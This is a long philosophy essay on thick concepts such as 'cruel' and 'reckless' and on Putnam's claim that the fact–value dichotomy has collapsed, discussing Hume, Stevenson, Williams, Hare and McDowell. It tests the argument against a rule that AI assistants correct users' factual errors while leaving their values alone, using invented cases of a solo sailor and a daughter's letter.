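# Thick concepts and the alleged collapse of the fact–value distinction

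## What is a thick concept, and which distinction is it said to undermine?

A thick concept is a concept whose use normally both describes something and evaluates it. Cruelty is a standard example, because someone who calls an act cruel says something about what happened and also condemns it. "Generous", "courageous", "tactful" and "reckless" work similarly. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little or no description. Philosophers have debated the implications of thick concepts since the middle of the twentieth century, and some, most famously Hilary Putnam, have concluded that no sharp line divides facts from values.

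That conclusion would matter outside philosophy. On a common view, an AI assistant may correct a person's factual errors but must leave the person's values alone. This rule, called the correction rule, seems to need the line between facts and values that Putnam rejected.

Two invented cases show where the difficulty would arise. In one, a man with a small sailing boat and some coastal experience asks an assistant to help him plan a solo crossing of the North Sea in January. He wants a route, a kit list and a sleep schedule. He calls the plan brave but says his friends call it reckless.

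In the other, a woman asks the assistant to make a letter to her father clearer. He is ill and getting worse, and the letter tells him that she will not visit or call again, and why. She says the letter is honest, not cruel.

If the sailor thinks that January gales are rare in the North Sea, he is wrong about the weather, and the assistant can tell him so. If he would rather run a serious risk of drowning than spend another winter indoors, that is a preference, and under the correction rule the assistant leaves it alone. "Reckless" is harder to classify. If his friends are right that the trip is reckless and he denies it, it is not obvious whether he has made a mistake about the sea or has merely weighed his own life differently than they do.

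### Thick and thin

Calling an act selfish condemns it, as calling it bad does, but also describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act is selfish only if the person gave herself some degree of priority over others, whereas "bad" leaves almost everything else about the act open. Many words outside morality also combine evaluation with description. "Gullible" and "open-minded" evaluate how people form beliefs, "shrewd" evaluates how they pursue their ends, and "banal" criticizes art.

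The label comes from Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have adapted it from "thick description", a phrase that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up. A thick description in their sense reports what people are doing, what they intend and what the act means locally, while a thin one reports only bodily movements. A thick description need not evaluate anything, so the borrowed word is a little misleading. The idea is older than the label. In 1952 the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare separated "primarily" evaluative words from "secondarily" evaluative ones, and his examples closely match what philosophers now call thin and thick.

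Williams's own examples include treachery, brutality, courage, gratitude and the lie. He thought such concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. They are world-guided because the facts determine whether they apply. People can apply them rightly or wrongly, and those who have learned one will often agree about a new case without discussion. The concepts are also action-guiding because, when one applies, somebody often has a reason to do something. The reason need not be decisive. A man could accept that a trip is reckless and still think he has better reasons to go.

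*Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* illustrates both features with infidelity. To accuse someone of infidelity is in part to evaluate what they did, but the accuser has to withdraw the charge if it turns out that the person broke no relevant agreement. Similarly, the sailor's friends might well have to withdraw "reckless" if they learned that a rescue vessel would follow his boat the whole way, even if nobody's values changed.

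But world-guidedness does not define thick concepts cleanly, because moral realists, who believe that there are facts about right and wrong, will say that thin concepts are world-guided too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an informative definition is unlikely to be neutral between the competing theories. For that reason, the definition at the start of this section includes the word "normally", which leaves open whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning or only part of how people usually use it.

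The edges of the category are also unclear. The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested that it may be vague whether "honest", for example, is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The daughter says "honest, not cruel" as if the two words excluded each other, but if "honest" describes her only as meaning what she writes, the letter could easily be both.

### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "fact–value distinction" for at least three different claims. An argument that refutes one may not refute the others, and much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them.

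One claim is that no "ought" follows from an "is". It goes back to *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that moral writers would reason for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is", then switch without remark to using "ought" in every sentence. He asked how this new relation could be deduced from others that were entirely different from it. Later philosophers generalised the point to say that, trivial cases aside, no valid argument runs from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion.

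Thick concepts threaten this claim most directly in an argument Philippa Foot published in 1958. She held that it is inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Calling a remark rude condemns it, so in her argument a condemnation follows from a description.

Hare replied that the same form of inference would take us from a person's nationality to an ethnic slur, and through the slur to contempt, which is absurd because nobody has to despise a man for where he was born. People who reject the contempt refuse the slur and use a neutral word. Foot's answer to this kind of move was that refusing a word does not make it false. A prune is still a prune, even if someone who dislikes the word insists on "dried plum". The exchange does not settle the matter, because neither side had established whether the condemnation is part of what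 "rude" means or only accompanies the word. If it is part of the meaning, Foot has her counterexample; otherwise, the gap between "is" and "ought" survives.

Williams thought that one part of the is–ought claim was clearly true. A conclusion about what to do, all things considered, never follows logically from the considerations that support it, because the person still has to judge what matters most on this occasion. The sailor could list the wave heights, his savings and his wish to go, but he would still need a further step to conclude "I should go." Williams thought this had little to do with ethics, since the same is true of someone choosing a hotel.

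The same name is also used for the claim that words and concepts are either descriptive or evaluative. How to understand this claim depends on a dispute about evaluative judgements. Cognitivists hold that these judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that they mainly serve to express or induce attitudes such as approval and desire, which cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* therefore distinguishes two versions of the claim. The strong version, which comes from traditional non-cognitivism, is that only descriptions can state facts. The weak version uses "descriptive" to mean just "not evaluative" and allows that evaluations may be factual too.

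Thick concepts are a problem for the strong version. Calling a killing murder seems both to state a fact about it and to condemn it. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer treated words like "hideous" and "virtue" as wholly evaluative, but according to the encyclopedia, extending this treatment to every thick word would imply that there is no fact about whether anyone has ever committed a murder. Most non-cognitivists have instead said that a thick word carries a description with an evaluation attached. Williams complained that these theorists found notions in language that seem to express "a union of fact and value", and brought the distinction to it themselves.

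The remaining claim is that values are not part of the world. This claim is about what exists and does not depend on language. Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact they call vice. He thought they would find only motives, passions and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", he wrote, adding that you find it only when you look into yourself and notice your own disapproval.

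Thick concepts damage the fact–value distinction much less than one might expect, and the best evidence is Williams's own position. He thought that their world-guidedness was enough to refute "the simplest oppositions of fact and value", but he also thought that ethics and science differ deeply. He argued for this by comparing ethics with colour. An explanation of how colour vision works also supports our colour judgements, because it shows how they put us in touch with physical things. An explanation of why some society came to sort people into the chaste and the unchaste does not support that society's judgements in this way. It leaves open whether this is a good way to live, and the facts that guide the use of "chaste" do not settle that question.

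He also warned that the existence of words that run fact and value together tells us little about whether values are in the world. If people project their values on to a world that contains none, their language has very likely grown up around the illusion, and we should expect it to be full of such words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the converse point that even a clean gap between two kinds of concept would not prove that there are no wholly evaluative properties.

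The fact–value distinction, in the modest sense, is the claim that describing and evaluating differ, and it allows for mixed and borderline cases. The fact–value dichotomy is the stronger claim that every judgement is either factual or evaluative, and that only factual judgements are open to reason. Putnam argued against the dichotomy. Thick concepts could hardly refute the modest distinction, since we need it even to say that "cruel" both describes and evaluates.

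### Where the correction rule comes from

Another part of Hume's *Treatise*, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, is a classic source of the idea that only factual judgements are open to reason. Hume argued there that ideas are true when they agree with the things they represent, but that "passions", his word for desires and emotions generally, represent nothing. My anger, like my thirst, is a state I am in, not a copy of something else. A passion therefore cannot be false, and only something that can be false can conflict with reason.

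He allowed two senses in which we may loosely call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead us to choose means that will not achieve our end. I want a fruit because I think it will taste excellent; convince me that it won't, and the wanting stops. Strictly speaking, even here the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion. Where there is no such false judgement, reason has nothing to object to, and Hume did not shrink from the consequence. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. (How exactly to read these passages is a matter of heated debate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* warns.)

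In the North Sea case, the doctrine allows the assistant to correct the sailor on two points. He may have a false belief about the conditions, or he may have chosen a boat or a route that will not get him across. Once he is right about both, his wanting to go is not contrary to reason. Hume also remarked that such errors are innocent, and that we pity a person for a mistake of fact where we might blame him for a vice. This may partly explain why it seems so unobjectionable for an assistant to correct them.

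The American philosopher Charles Stevenson extended the idea from one person's desires to disputes between people. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he distinguished disagreement in belief, where one person believes something and the other disbelieves it, from disagreement in "interest", where one person favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to let the difference stand. He later replaced "interest" with "attitude", which is now the usual term.

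In Stevenson's example, A wants to go to the cinema and B to the symphony. A mentions that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, and B answers that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each offers a fact in the hope of changing what the other wants, and often this works, because many disagreements in attitude are rooted in disagreements in belief. But Stevenson also imagined two people who know every consequence of a public dole for the poor and still disagree about whether it would be good, because one is sympathetic by temperament and the other is cold. He said there is no rational method for resolving a disagreement like that. In a case even closer to the sailor's, from his 1944 book and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees with her about the dangers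 but wants to play anyway. Economists have a similar dispute about disagreement over ends, in which Lionel Robbins takes Stevenson's side and Amartya Sen opposes it.

Hume and Stevenson give a reason to think that facts can correct a value only by correcting a belief it rests on. But this does not establish the correction rule, or show that one ought to leave other people's values alone. Stevenson drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought that where reasons run out, A may still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that B comes to care about them. He saw nothing to scorn in this, since it is how personalities grow. Moving from "no one can refute your values" to "an assistant must not touch them" requires a further premise about what an assistant is for.

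Work on AI alignment supplies a candidate. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person it serves wants. Such an AI can be wrong about the facts, or about what its user wants, because the definition concerns what it aims to do. But the user's wants set that aim, so the definition treats facts and values very differently. If the user is a sailor planning a crossing, a true forecast helps him get what he wants, while talking him out of caring about the crossing would change what the AI is supposed to aim for.

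The daughter may want someone to tell her if her letter is cruel, and then an assistant that keeps quiet is failing to do what she wants. So intent alignment supports a slightly weaker version of the usual correction rule, which is that an assistant should not set out to revise a person's values uninvited.

OpenAI has published similar thoughts about its own models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* discusses the company's description of how its models should behave. It says that if OpenAI trained its models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and it gives human autonomy as a reason not to. That passage is about following instructions, so it is only loosely related to the correction rule. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* is closer to the rule, since it says that models should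 help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an online essay about the same document, asks for what these passages lack, a model that explicitly identifies empirical claims and separates them from value judgements.

### The argument against the rule

Whether any model, or any person, could do that reliably is what thick concepts put in doubt. The argument runs as follows.

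1. To follow the correction rule, an assistant must sort a person's errors into factual ones, which it may correct, and evaluative ones, which it must leave alone.
2. Judgements that use thick concepts, such as "this crossing is brave, not reckless", resist such sorting, because they describe and evaluate at once.
3. So an assistant cannot follow the correction rule where thick judgements are concerned.

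If the argument works, the exception is a large one, because people usually ask an assistant whether a plan is reckless or a letter is cruel, and rarely whether a plan is good or bad in general.

Some recent work on AI takes a view that sounds like the second step. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models do not separate knowledge from values, because they learn to produce answers that satisfy people, and such answers must typically be both correct and good. If so, an assistant may bring values in even when it means only to correct a fact, for instance by choosing to mention the water temperature first. But this claim is about how the answers are produced, and a system that learned facts and values together could still label them separately when asked. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) borrows the philosophers' vocabulary more openly and proposes "thick models of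 value", structured ways of representing values that constrain what can count as a value without settling which ones to endorse. These are broader than thick concepts, and arguing for them does not by itself refute the correction rule.

The weak point in the argument, if it has one, is probably the move from errors in the first step to judgements in the second, because a judgement that mixes description and evaluation can rest on a purely factual mistake. If the sailor denies that the trip is reckless because he has misread a pilot chart, the assistant can correct his reading without using the word "reckless". Much also depends on how strongly we take "resist". The rule asks for something impossible if nobody could separate the description from the evaluation even in principle, but if separating them is merely difficult, the rule is just hard to apply, as most worthwhile rules are.

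The argument requires a case in which someone has made no factual mistakes but is still wrong. Suppose the sailor accepts the forecast, the water temperature, the odds of a capsize and the hours a lifeboat would take to reach him, but still says that the crossing is not reckless. His friends think he is wrong, not just that his tastes differ from theirs.

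## What did Putnam argue, and what did he say had collapsed?

The sailor's friends agree with him about the weather, the boat and the odds, so on the view that Putnam attacked, they differ from him only in attitude, and no reasoning could show that one attitude is better than the other. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) argued that philosophers never had a good reason to believe this. His case takes up the first two chapters, which he gave as lectures at Northwestern University's law school in 2000. He begins with what the logical positivists meant by "fact", then discusses the values that scientists rely on when they choose between theories, and then turns to thick concepts, with "cruel" as his main example.

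### A distinction and a dichotomy

Putnam argued that the dichotomy between facts and values had collapsed, but he was happy to keep the distinction. He took this contrast between dichotomies and distinctions from the American pragmatist John Dewey, whose attacks on "dualisms" readers often mistook for attacks on the underlying distinctions. An ordinary distinction need not apply to every case, but a dichotomy has to cover every judgement. When a judgement fits neither side, defenders of the dichotomy therefore conclude that the speaker is confused or has said nothing.

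His model was the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by virtue of their meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which are not ("robins have feathers"). The distinction is harmless when it is used only to sort easy cases. But Kant insisted on placing mathematics on one side or the other, and the positivists insisted on doing the same with every sentence of theoretical physics. Putnam thought that mathematics might be unlike either example. The philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the whole idea in a 1950 lecture, and most philosophers then gave up the ambitious version. Putnam kept a modest version, in which some sentences are trivially true by their meaning and others are not, but very little follows from the difference.

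Putnam wanted to treat facts and values in the same way. Some judgements contain words like "ought", "virtue" or "wrong" in their ethical uses, and it can help to distinguish these from other judgements, just as it can help to distinguish chemical judgements from the rest. Nobody infers from the distinction between chemical and other judgements that chemistry is subjective. He said the dichotomy is really a thesis that ethics is not about matters of fact, and that people accept it because they mistake it for a distinction. He also called it "a thought-stopper", because people say "that's a value judgement" when they want to stop arguing. An assistant that followed the correction rule crudely would use the dichotomy this way when the sailor asked whether his friends were right.

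### What the positivists meant by "fact"

The logical positivists were a group of philosophers and scientists, centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, who wanted to make philosophy scientific. They sorted all apparent judgements into the analytic, the factual (which observation can test) and the meaningless, and they put ethics in the last group. Putnam points out that Rudolf Carnap, the positivist he discusses most, did this without examining any ethical concept in detail, relying entirely on the notion of a fact.

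That notion came from Hume, for whom a fact was roughly something we can have a sense impression of, so he could find no fact of vice in a murder. In 1928 Carnap still held that every factual statement could be translated into statements about one's own sense experiences. By then, however, physicists were talking about electrons and curved space-time, and Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of small particles in a fluid had convinced almost all of them that atoms were real. Read strictly, the positivists' criterion made talk of electrons, or even of bacteria, either a roundabout way of reporting observations or nonsense, as they considered ethics to be. Carnap loosened the criterion a little in 1936. In 1938 he stopped requiring that every factual term be reducible to observation, and allowed "electron" to remain undefined as long as the theory containing it helped to predict experience.

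With this concession, he lost his argument against ethics. The early positivists could reject the single sentence "murder is wrong" because nobody could name an observation that would confirm it. But hardly any sentence of theoretical physics passes that test on its own. Putnam's *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction* gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which implies no testable prediction without further assumptions. If only whole theories can be tested, a value judgement might be part of a theory that passes. Quine further weakened the positivists' position by arguing that the sentences of science do not divide neatly into factual and conventional ones. He described our inherited beliefs as a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", and the economist Vivian Walsh added that, for all the positivists could now show, it might also be "red with values".

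Putnam also imagines Carnap questioning a historian who has called a Roman emperor cruel and says that she means it as a description. Carnap would have to ask whether "cruel" is an observation term, like "blue" or "hot", or a theoretical term, like "charge". It is neither, because no simple test detects cruelty, and the historian is trying to make sense of how the emperor acted and how it looked to other people, not postulating a hidden quantity to predict his behaviour. This seems right, but Putnam himself says that "irritated" and "delighted" do not fit Carnap's scheme either, and those words name no virtue or vice. So the example shows that the positivists' idea of description was too narrow, but leaves open whether a better one would include evaluation.

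The same holds for the whole historical argument. It works well against Carnap, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people can hold the dichotomy for other reasons. Quine held something close to it for a different reason. *Quine on Ethics* (1998) attributes to him a fairly conventional non-cognitivism, according to which ethics is "methodologically infirm" because it does not respond to observation as science does. His position may not have been stable, since Feleppa notes in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics* that he also seemed to voice the opposite commitment. Rosiak-Zięba (2018), in *On Entanglement of Fact and Value in the Views of Hilary Putnam*, complains that Putnam uses Quine's attack on the analytic–synthetic line but ignores his separation of ethics from science. Even a follower of Quine who puts value claims into the fabric, as Nelson does in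 *The last dogma of empiricism?*, may want to keep some contrast. Nelson concludes that a difference may remain, perhaps one of degree.

Stevenson is a harder case for Putnam. He contrasted disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude, and this contrast between two states of mind holds whether the beliefs are about tables or electrons. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, thinks Putnam was wrong to concentrate on Carnap, who touched on ethics only in passing, when Stevenson had studied how moral arguments go in practice. A better theory of electrons does not settle the sailor's quarrel with his friends, which is the kind of quarrel Stevenson described.

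Putnam would probably have said that the quarrel is unreal. In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction* he remarks that philosophers like to imagine two people who agree on the facts and disagree about values, and asks when a Nazi and an anti-Nazi ever agreed on the facts. He has a point about politics, but pure disagreement in attitude could be rare and still possible. Two people who have read the same forecast seem a much easier case of it than a Nazi and an anti-Nazi.

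*The Last Collapse?*, an essay review that *Philosophy of Science* put online in 2022, also criticizes Putnam's history. It says that he overlooks interesting motives behind the positivist movement and disregards a "now-enormous" literature in the philosophy of science on descriptive and evaluative statements. As a result, it finds the philosophy of language and the ethical theory he offers in support of the collapse "somewhat weak". It likes the book best where he turns to economics and shows how an inflated dichotomy can affect policy. Putnam's history also leaves out Otto Neurath, a leading member of the Vienna Circle. According to *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, Neurath was famous in his day for trying to give social and political values a positive role in choosing theories. "The positivists" is therefore a misleading label for Putnam's target, but this does little to support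 the dichotomy, since Neurath would have agreed with Putnam about values in science.

### The values that scientists rely on

The data usually fit more than one theory, so scientists also judge theories by their simplicity, coherence and plausibility, and the physicist Paul Dirac spoke of their beauty. Putnam calls these qualities epistemic values. Like the American pragmatists, he treats judgements about them as normative because they concern how we ought to reason. Carnap spent much of his time from the early 1950s trying to replace such judgements with an algorithm for choosing hypotheses, but he failed. If all value judgements are subjective, then the judgements physics depends on are subjective too.

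Putnam argues, crediting the philosopher Roderick Firth, that nobody can check whether simplicity and coherence have a track record of leading to the truth without using those same values. This is his reply to the objection that their track record makes them different from ethical values. Someone who wants to show that simpler theories have usually turned out to be true has to decide which past theories were true and which reports of old experiments to trust, and she will decide by asking what is coherent, plausible and so on. Even the claim that scientists predict better than people who rely on religious authority or tradition is a hypothesis that we accept by these standards. Putnam admits that this justification is circular and says it is "still justification enough for most of us". Since scientists have no outside justification for their standards either, he thinks it is unfair to demand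 one for ethical values.

He adds that a judgement can be objective without describing any object. Some philosophers say that mathematical truths describe abstract objects, which do not interact with anything in the physical world. Putnam asks whether mathematics would work any less well if these objects stopped existing. If it would not, they do not help explain why mathematics succeeds, and we should stop assuming that a judgement must correspond to an object to be correct. He thinks that "murder is wrong" can likewise be correct without corresponding to an object.

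This defeats one common argument, which infers that something is subjective from the fact that it is a value. Anyone who wants to keep that conclusion for ethics must now say what is wrong with ethical values in particular. There are plausible candidates, and Quine's was that ethics lacks the check that observation gives science. A forecaster may prefer one weather model to another partly because it is simpler, but if the model predicts a calm Friday and a gale arrives, the forecast has failed, and the forecaster's values did not produce that failure. It is hard to say what observation would similarly show that a sailor was wrong to judge the crossing worth the risk. Putnam could reply that epistemic values also guide how much one bad forecast should count against a model. That is true, but whether the gale arrives does not depend on those values.

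Faerna accepts entanglement but raises a different objection. Circular justification may be enough for people who already share the values in the circle, as scientists mostly do. But the dichotomy became attractive because of moral disputes between people who do not share values, and in those disputes each side can go on justifying itself by its own standards indefinitely. Putnam advises people in such disputes to keep investigating and discussing democratically, knowing they may be wrong. Faerna asks whether this advice is more than a solemn statement of what democrats already value.

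Epistemic values also differ from ethical ones. The sociologist Steven Yearley noted in passing in his review of the book, *A split path to a single unified truth* (Times Higher Education, 2003), that simplicity is "not yet an ethical value". Rosiak-Zięba develops this point further. If establishing any fact involves epistemic evaluation, then "photon" depends on values just as "cruel" does, but the values involved are epistemic, and few people ever found those suspicious. A defender of the dichotomy could accept all of this and still exclude morality from science. The analogy with science therefore allows for objective ethical values but doesn't show that any exist. To show that, Putnam needs cases in which moral evaluation is part of the description itself.

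### Williams and the absolute conception

Putnam thought that by the time he gave his lectures, philosophers mostly defended the dichotomy with metaphysics, and he regarded Williams's version as the most sophisticated. Williams accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true in the same sense as "grass is green", but he held that neither sentence describes the world as it is independently of anyone's point of view. Scientists from another planet, with different eyes, might have no word for green and no interest in grass. But if they investigated well enough, they and we might converge on the same physics. Williams called the description that all such investigators would reach the "absolute conception of the world". In his view, ethical statements do not belong to it and are true only in relation to some social world.

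Putnam's most effective reply is that the distinction between what falls inside and outside the absolute conception is not the distinction between facts and values. Grass and its colour fall outside the absolute conception, as cruelty does. He quotes Walsh's observation that economists have to study things like a shade of green that customers refused to buy and the effect of drought on grassland, none of which is likely to appear in a finished physics. If judgements outside the absolute conception could not be corrected, an assistant could not correct someone about the colour of a lawn.

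He also doubted that there is an absolute conception. In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction* he says we have no evidence that science is converging on one picture. Newton's equations are still good approximations, but general relativity replaced the picture of gravity behind them, and some later theory may replace general relativity. Putnam also objected to Williams's explanation of the absolute conception as what investigators would come to believe because things really are that way. This explanation uses the ideas of belief and truth, but on Williams's own view physics cannot account for what anyone believes or refers to. Putnam concluded that, if everything outside physics depends on a perspective, the idea of the absolute does too.

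Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, answered that Putnam had misread him. He had claimed that we can tell, from within our own thinking, that some of our concepts depend less than others on human peculiarities, not that anyone could describe the world without concepts. He added that the absolute conception need not include an account of how words refer to things. He also denied that it would be better than more local ways of thinking, because people need concepts rooted in their culture and history to understand their own lives. He called it a scientistic error to assume that it would be better, even for people who denied that an absolute conception was possible.

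Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, denied having held either view and said he had taken the absolute conception to be a complete description of the world. Whether or not it is complete, it gives a defender of the fact–value dichotomy little help. If it is complete, it must include the fact that "the sun" refers to the sun, which both men agreed physics could not supply. If it is incomplete, as Williams's answer seems to imply, Putnam's objection is much weaker, but then some facts lie outside the conception, and the absence of ethical truths from it is no reason to think less of them.

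Williams had a better contrast. As Putnam reports, he held that all human beings share the interests that colour words serve, while the interests behind a thick concept may belong to one community and conflict with those of another. Putnam replied in 2001 that a true judgement is true even for people who don't need the concept. For example, few people besides sailors need the concept of a lee shore, a coast towards which the wind is blowing, but whether a coast is a lee shore doesn't depend on who is looking at it. The reply is less convincing for "chaste", because many outsiders know exactly what the word is for and reject it. "Reckless" probably falls in between, since nearly everyone has an interest in staying alive but people differ a good deal over which risks are worth taking.

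Their dispute over the Aztecs bears more directly on the correction rule. Williams thought that the question of whether a way of life was right does not arise when that life is too remote to be an option for us. Putnam objected that the Aztecs sacrificed people because they believed that supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. Since Williams allows us to call that belief false, Putnam asked why we may not also call the practice wrong. This is a good objection to Williams, but Hume and Stevenson could accept the example without changing their views, since both allowed that a practice loses its support when it rests on a false belief. Unlike the Aztecs, the sailor has no false belief of that kind.

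### "Cruel"

Putnam imagines a parent asking what a child's teacher is like and being told "he is very cruel". The answer criticizes him both as a teacher and as a man. The speaker does not need to add that he is not a good man, and could not call him "a very cruel person and a good man" without explaining when he is cruel and when he is good. Putnam uses the example to show that "cruel" can condemn on its own. A historian, however, may use the same word to describe a monarch as exceptionally cruel, or to help explain a series of revolts by tracing them to the cruelties of his government.

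The two examples alone do little to refute the dichotomy, because a defender could say that the remark about the teacher is a value judgement, the remark about the monarch is a factual one, and English happens to use one word for both. But Putnam's main claim is that even the historian's use of the word depends on evaluation. He says that to apply such words with any discrimination, one must be able to take up an evaluative point of view, at least in imagination. Someone who thought that "brave" just meant "not afraid to risk life and limb" could not follow Socrates when he separates bravery from rashness. Under that definition, the sailor's crossing is brave, but so is every reckless crossing made without fear.

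One way to defend the dichotomy is to treat such words as purely factual. Hare did this with "rude", using a story from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A boy spat in a classmate's face, and the classmate hit him. The teacher said this was rude. The boy who had thrown the punch grinned at the other and said, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare concluded that someone can accept that an act meets the descriptive conditions for rudeness without thinking any worse of it.

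Putnam replies that the boy may well have thought both that there was something wrong with being rude and that the other boy deserved it. He points out that it is worth saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, but pointless to say the same of going to a restaurant, because rudeness needs an excuse. He also rejects Hare's test, which is that nobody can sincerely call something good or bad without being moved to favour or oppose it. As the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued, people who are bored, weak or in despair often fail to want what they judge to be good. These are fair objections to Hare's use of the story, but they do not show that condemnation is part of the meaning of "rude". Hare agreed that the word normally expresses disapproval, and the expectation of disapproval would be enough to explain why only the remark about rudeness is worth making.

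The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie treated cruelty as a natural fact in his argument against moral properties. He asked what could connect the natural fact that an act is a piece of deliberate cruelty, "causing pain just for fun", with the supposed moral fact that it is wrong. A person who perceived the wrongness would have to perceive the natural features, the wrongness and a mysterious link between them, which Mackie found too strange to believe. Putnam accuses him of being "simply blind to the problem", because he counted cruelty among the natural facts without noticing that one needs an evaluative outlook to recognise it. That seems true of how Mackie wrote. But Mackie could drop the word "cruelty" and ask why it is wrong to cause pain just for fun, and his puzzle would be no easier. Putnam needed a separate answer to it, and he refers readers to another of his essays for that.

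The other way to escape is to split the word into a description and an evaluation. Hare seems to have favoured this for "cruel", with "causing to suffer deeply" as the description and something like "wrong" as the evaluation. Putnam gives two counterexamples to this description. Before anaesthetics, every operation caused great pain, but surgeons were not normally being cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to stop him or her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. So causing great pain is neither necessary nor sufficient for cruelty. Likewise, the amount of pain the daughter's letter causes her father will not settle whether it is cruel.

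Hare could say that he meant suffering in a richer sense, which would cover a ruined life. But Putnam thinks that "suffering deeply" is then evaluative, since "suffering" does not just mean pain and "deep" does not just mean a lot of it. So Hare's description either picks out the wrong acts or is itself evaluative. This is a good argument against one proposed description of cruelty, but a longer and more careful description might still get both the surgeon and the ruined talent right in neutral words. Putnam relied mainly on an argument by John McDowell for the claim that nobody can be sure of producing such a description.

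## Can the description in "cruel" be separated from the evaluation?

Hare's account of "cruel" applied a general view, usually called the two-component analysis, that Stevenson had also held. On this view, someone who calls an act courageous says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, A, B and C, and approves of it because it has them. This is roughly how Blomberg (2007) paraphrases both men in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. If the analysis is right, someone who felt no approval could still say that the act has A, B and C, and would leave out nothing factual.

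Description and evaluation can easily be separated in some words. "Kraut" means German and adds contempt, so anyone who knows who is German knows whom a speaker will call Krauts. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin 2017) discusses a similar example from Simon Blackburn, a British non-cognitivist, in which some slim teenagers start to say "fat" with a sneer. Other people can agree with them about who is fat without sneering. Hare thought that moral words worked in much the same way, and he had a theoretical reason to want this, because the description gives the speaker a rule to follow. If I call one act courageous, I have to call other acts of the same descriptive kind courageous too, so my judgements can be consistent or inconsistent even if they mainly express attitudes.

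The two-component analysis is the simplest version of separability, the view that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part that one can in principle tell apart. Inseparability is the denial of this view. Non-cognitivists have to keep attitudes and descriptions apart, but cognitivists can accept separability too. As Elstein and Hurka point out in *From Thick to Thin* (2009), Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who both thought that moral judgements express beliefs, defined thick concepts by means of thin ones.

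### McDowell's outsider

In a 1981 paper, McDowell imagined a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to predict which acts its members will call virtuous in that sense. McDowell thought someone could follow the use of a word without sharing the admiration behind it. But his outsider does not even try to understand why anyone would admire these acts, and relies entirely on neutral description.

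1. If a thick concept splits into an attitude and a neutral description with the same extension as the concept, then an outsider could master the word from the description alone.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. So thick concepts do not split in this way.

A word's extension is the set of all things, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. Someone who has mastered the extension can apply the word correctly to new cases and notice their own mistakes, so memorising a list of past uses is not enough.

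Hare denied the second premise, and whether outsiders can follow a community's usage is a separate question. But many of McDowell's opponents grant the premise and ask what follows from it. Elstein and Hurka think the argument fails, but they find the premise "compelling" for the thick concepts that matter in ethics.

McDowell wanted to refute non-cognitivism. He thought that non-cognitivists who gave up the matching description could no longer say that people apply concepts when they make moral judgements, and would have to treat such judgements as "a kind of sounding off". Blomberg doubts this, because non-cognitivists can ask for less consistency than Hare did. Blackburn thinks we should worry if we react differently to two cases and cannot point to any difference between them, but he does not think that all the cases we react to in the same way must share a descriptive feature. People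 find very different things funny, for example, and can still argue sensibly about whether a joke is funny. This seems enough to defend non-cognitivism against McDowell's argument, but it does not support the two-component analysis.

### Why the outsider might fail

The usual explanation for the outsider's failure is that evaluative words are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no unifying feature that can be stated without evaluation. Kirchin illustrates the idea with a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, sharing it might be kinder, even if it would harm her teeth. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and there is no obvious limit to the facts that could matter. An outsider could summarise all the kind acts so far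 in neutral terms, but the next act might combine the same features in a way that made it cruel.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen states the shapelessness claim more exactly, as the claim that no real similarity unites the things an evaluative word applies to, if the similarity must be statable in non-evaluative terms that we can understand independently. This is meant to hold whether or not such a similarity is part of the word's meaning, which makes the claim much stronger. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, since nobody could have learned it by thinking about what "water" means. All cruel acts might likewise share a descriptive feature that competent speakers know nothing about. "Cruel" would then have a descriptive shape, which an outsider could in principle identify. So the fact that nobody has managed to define "cruel" in neutral words is only weak evidence that it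 is shapeless.

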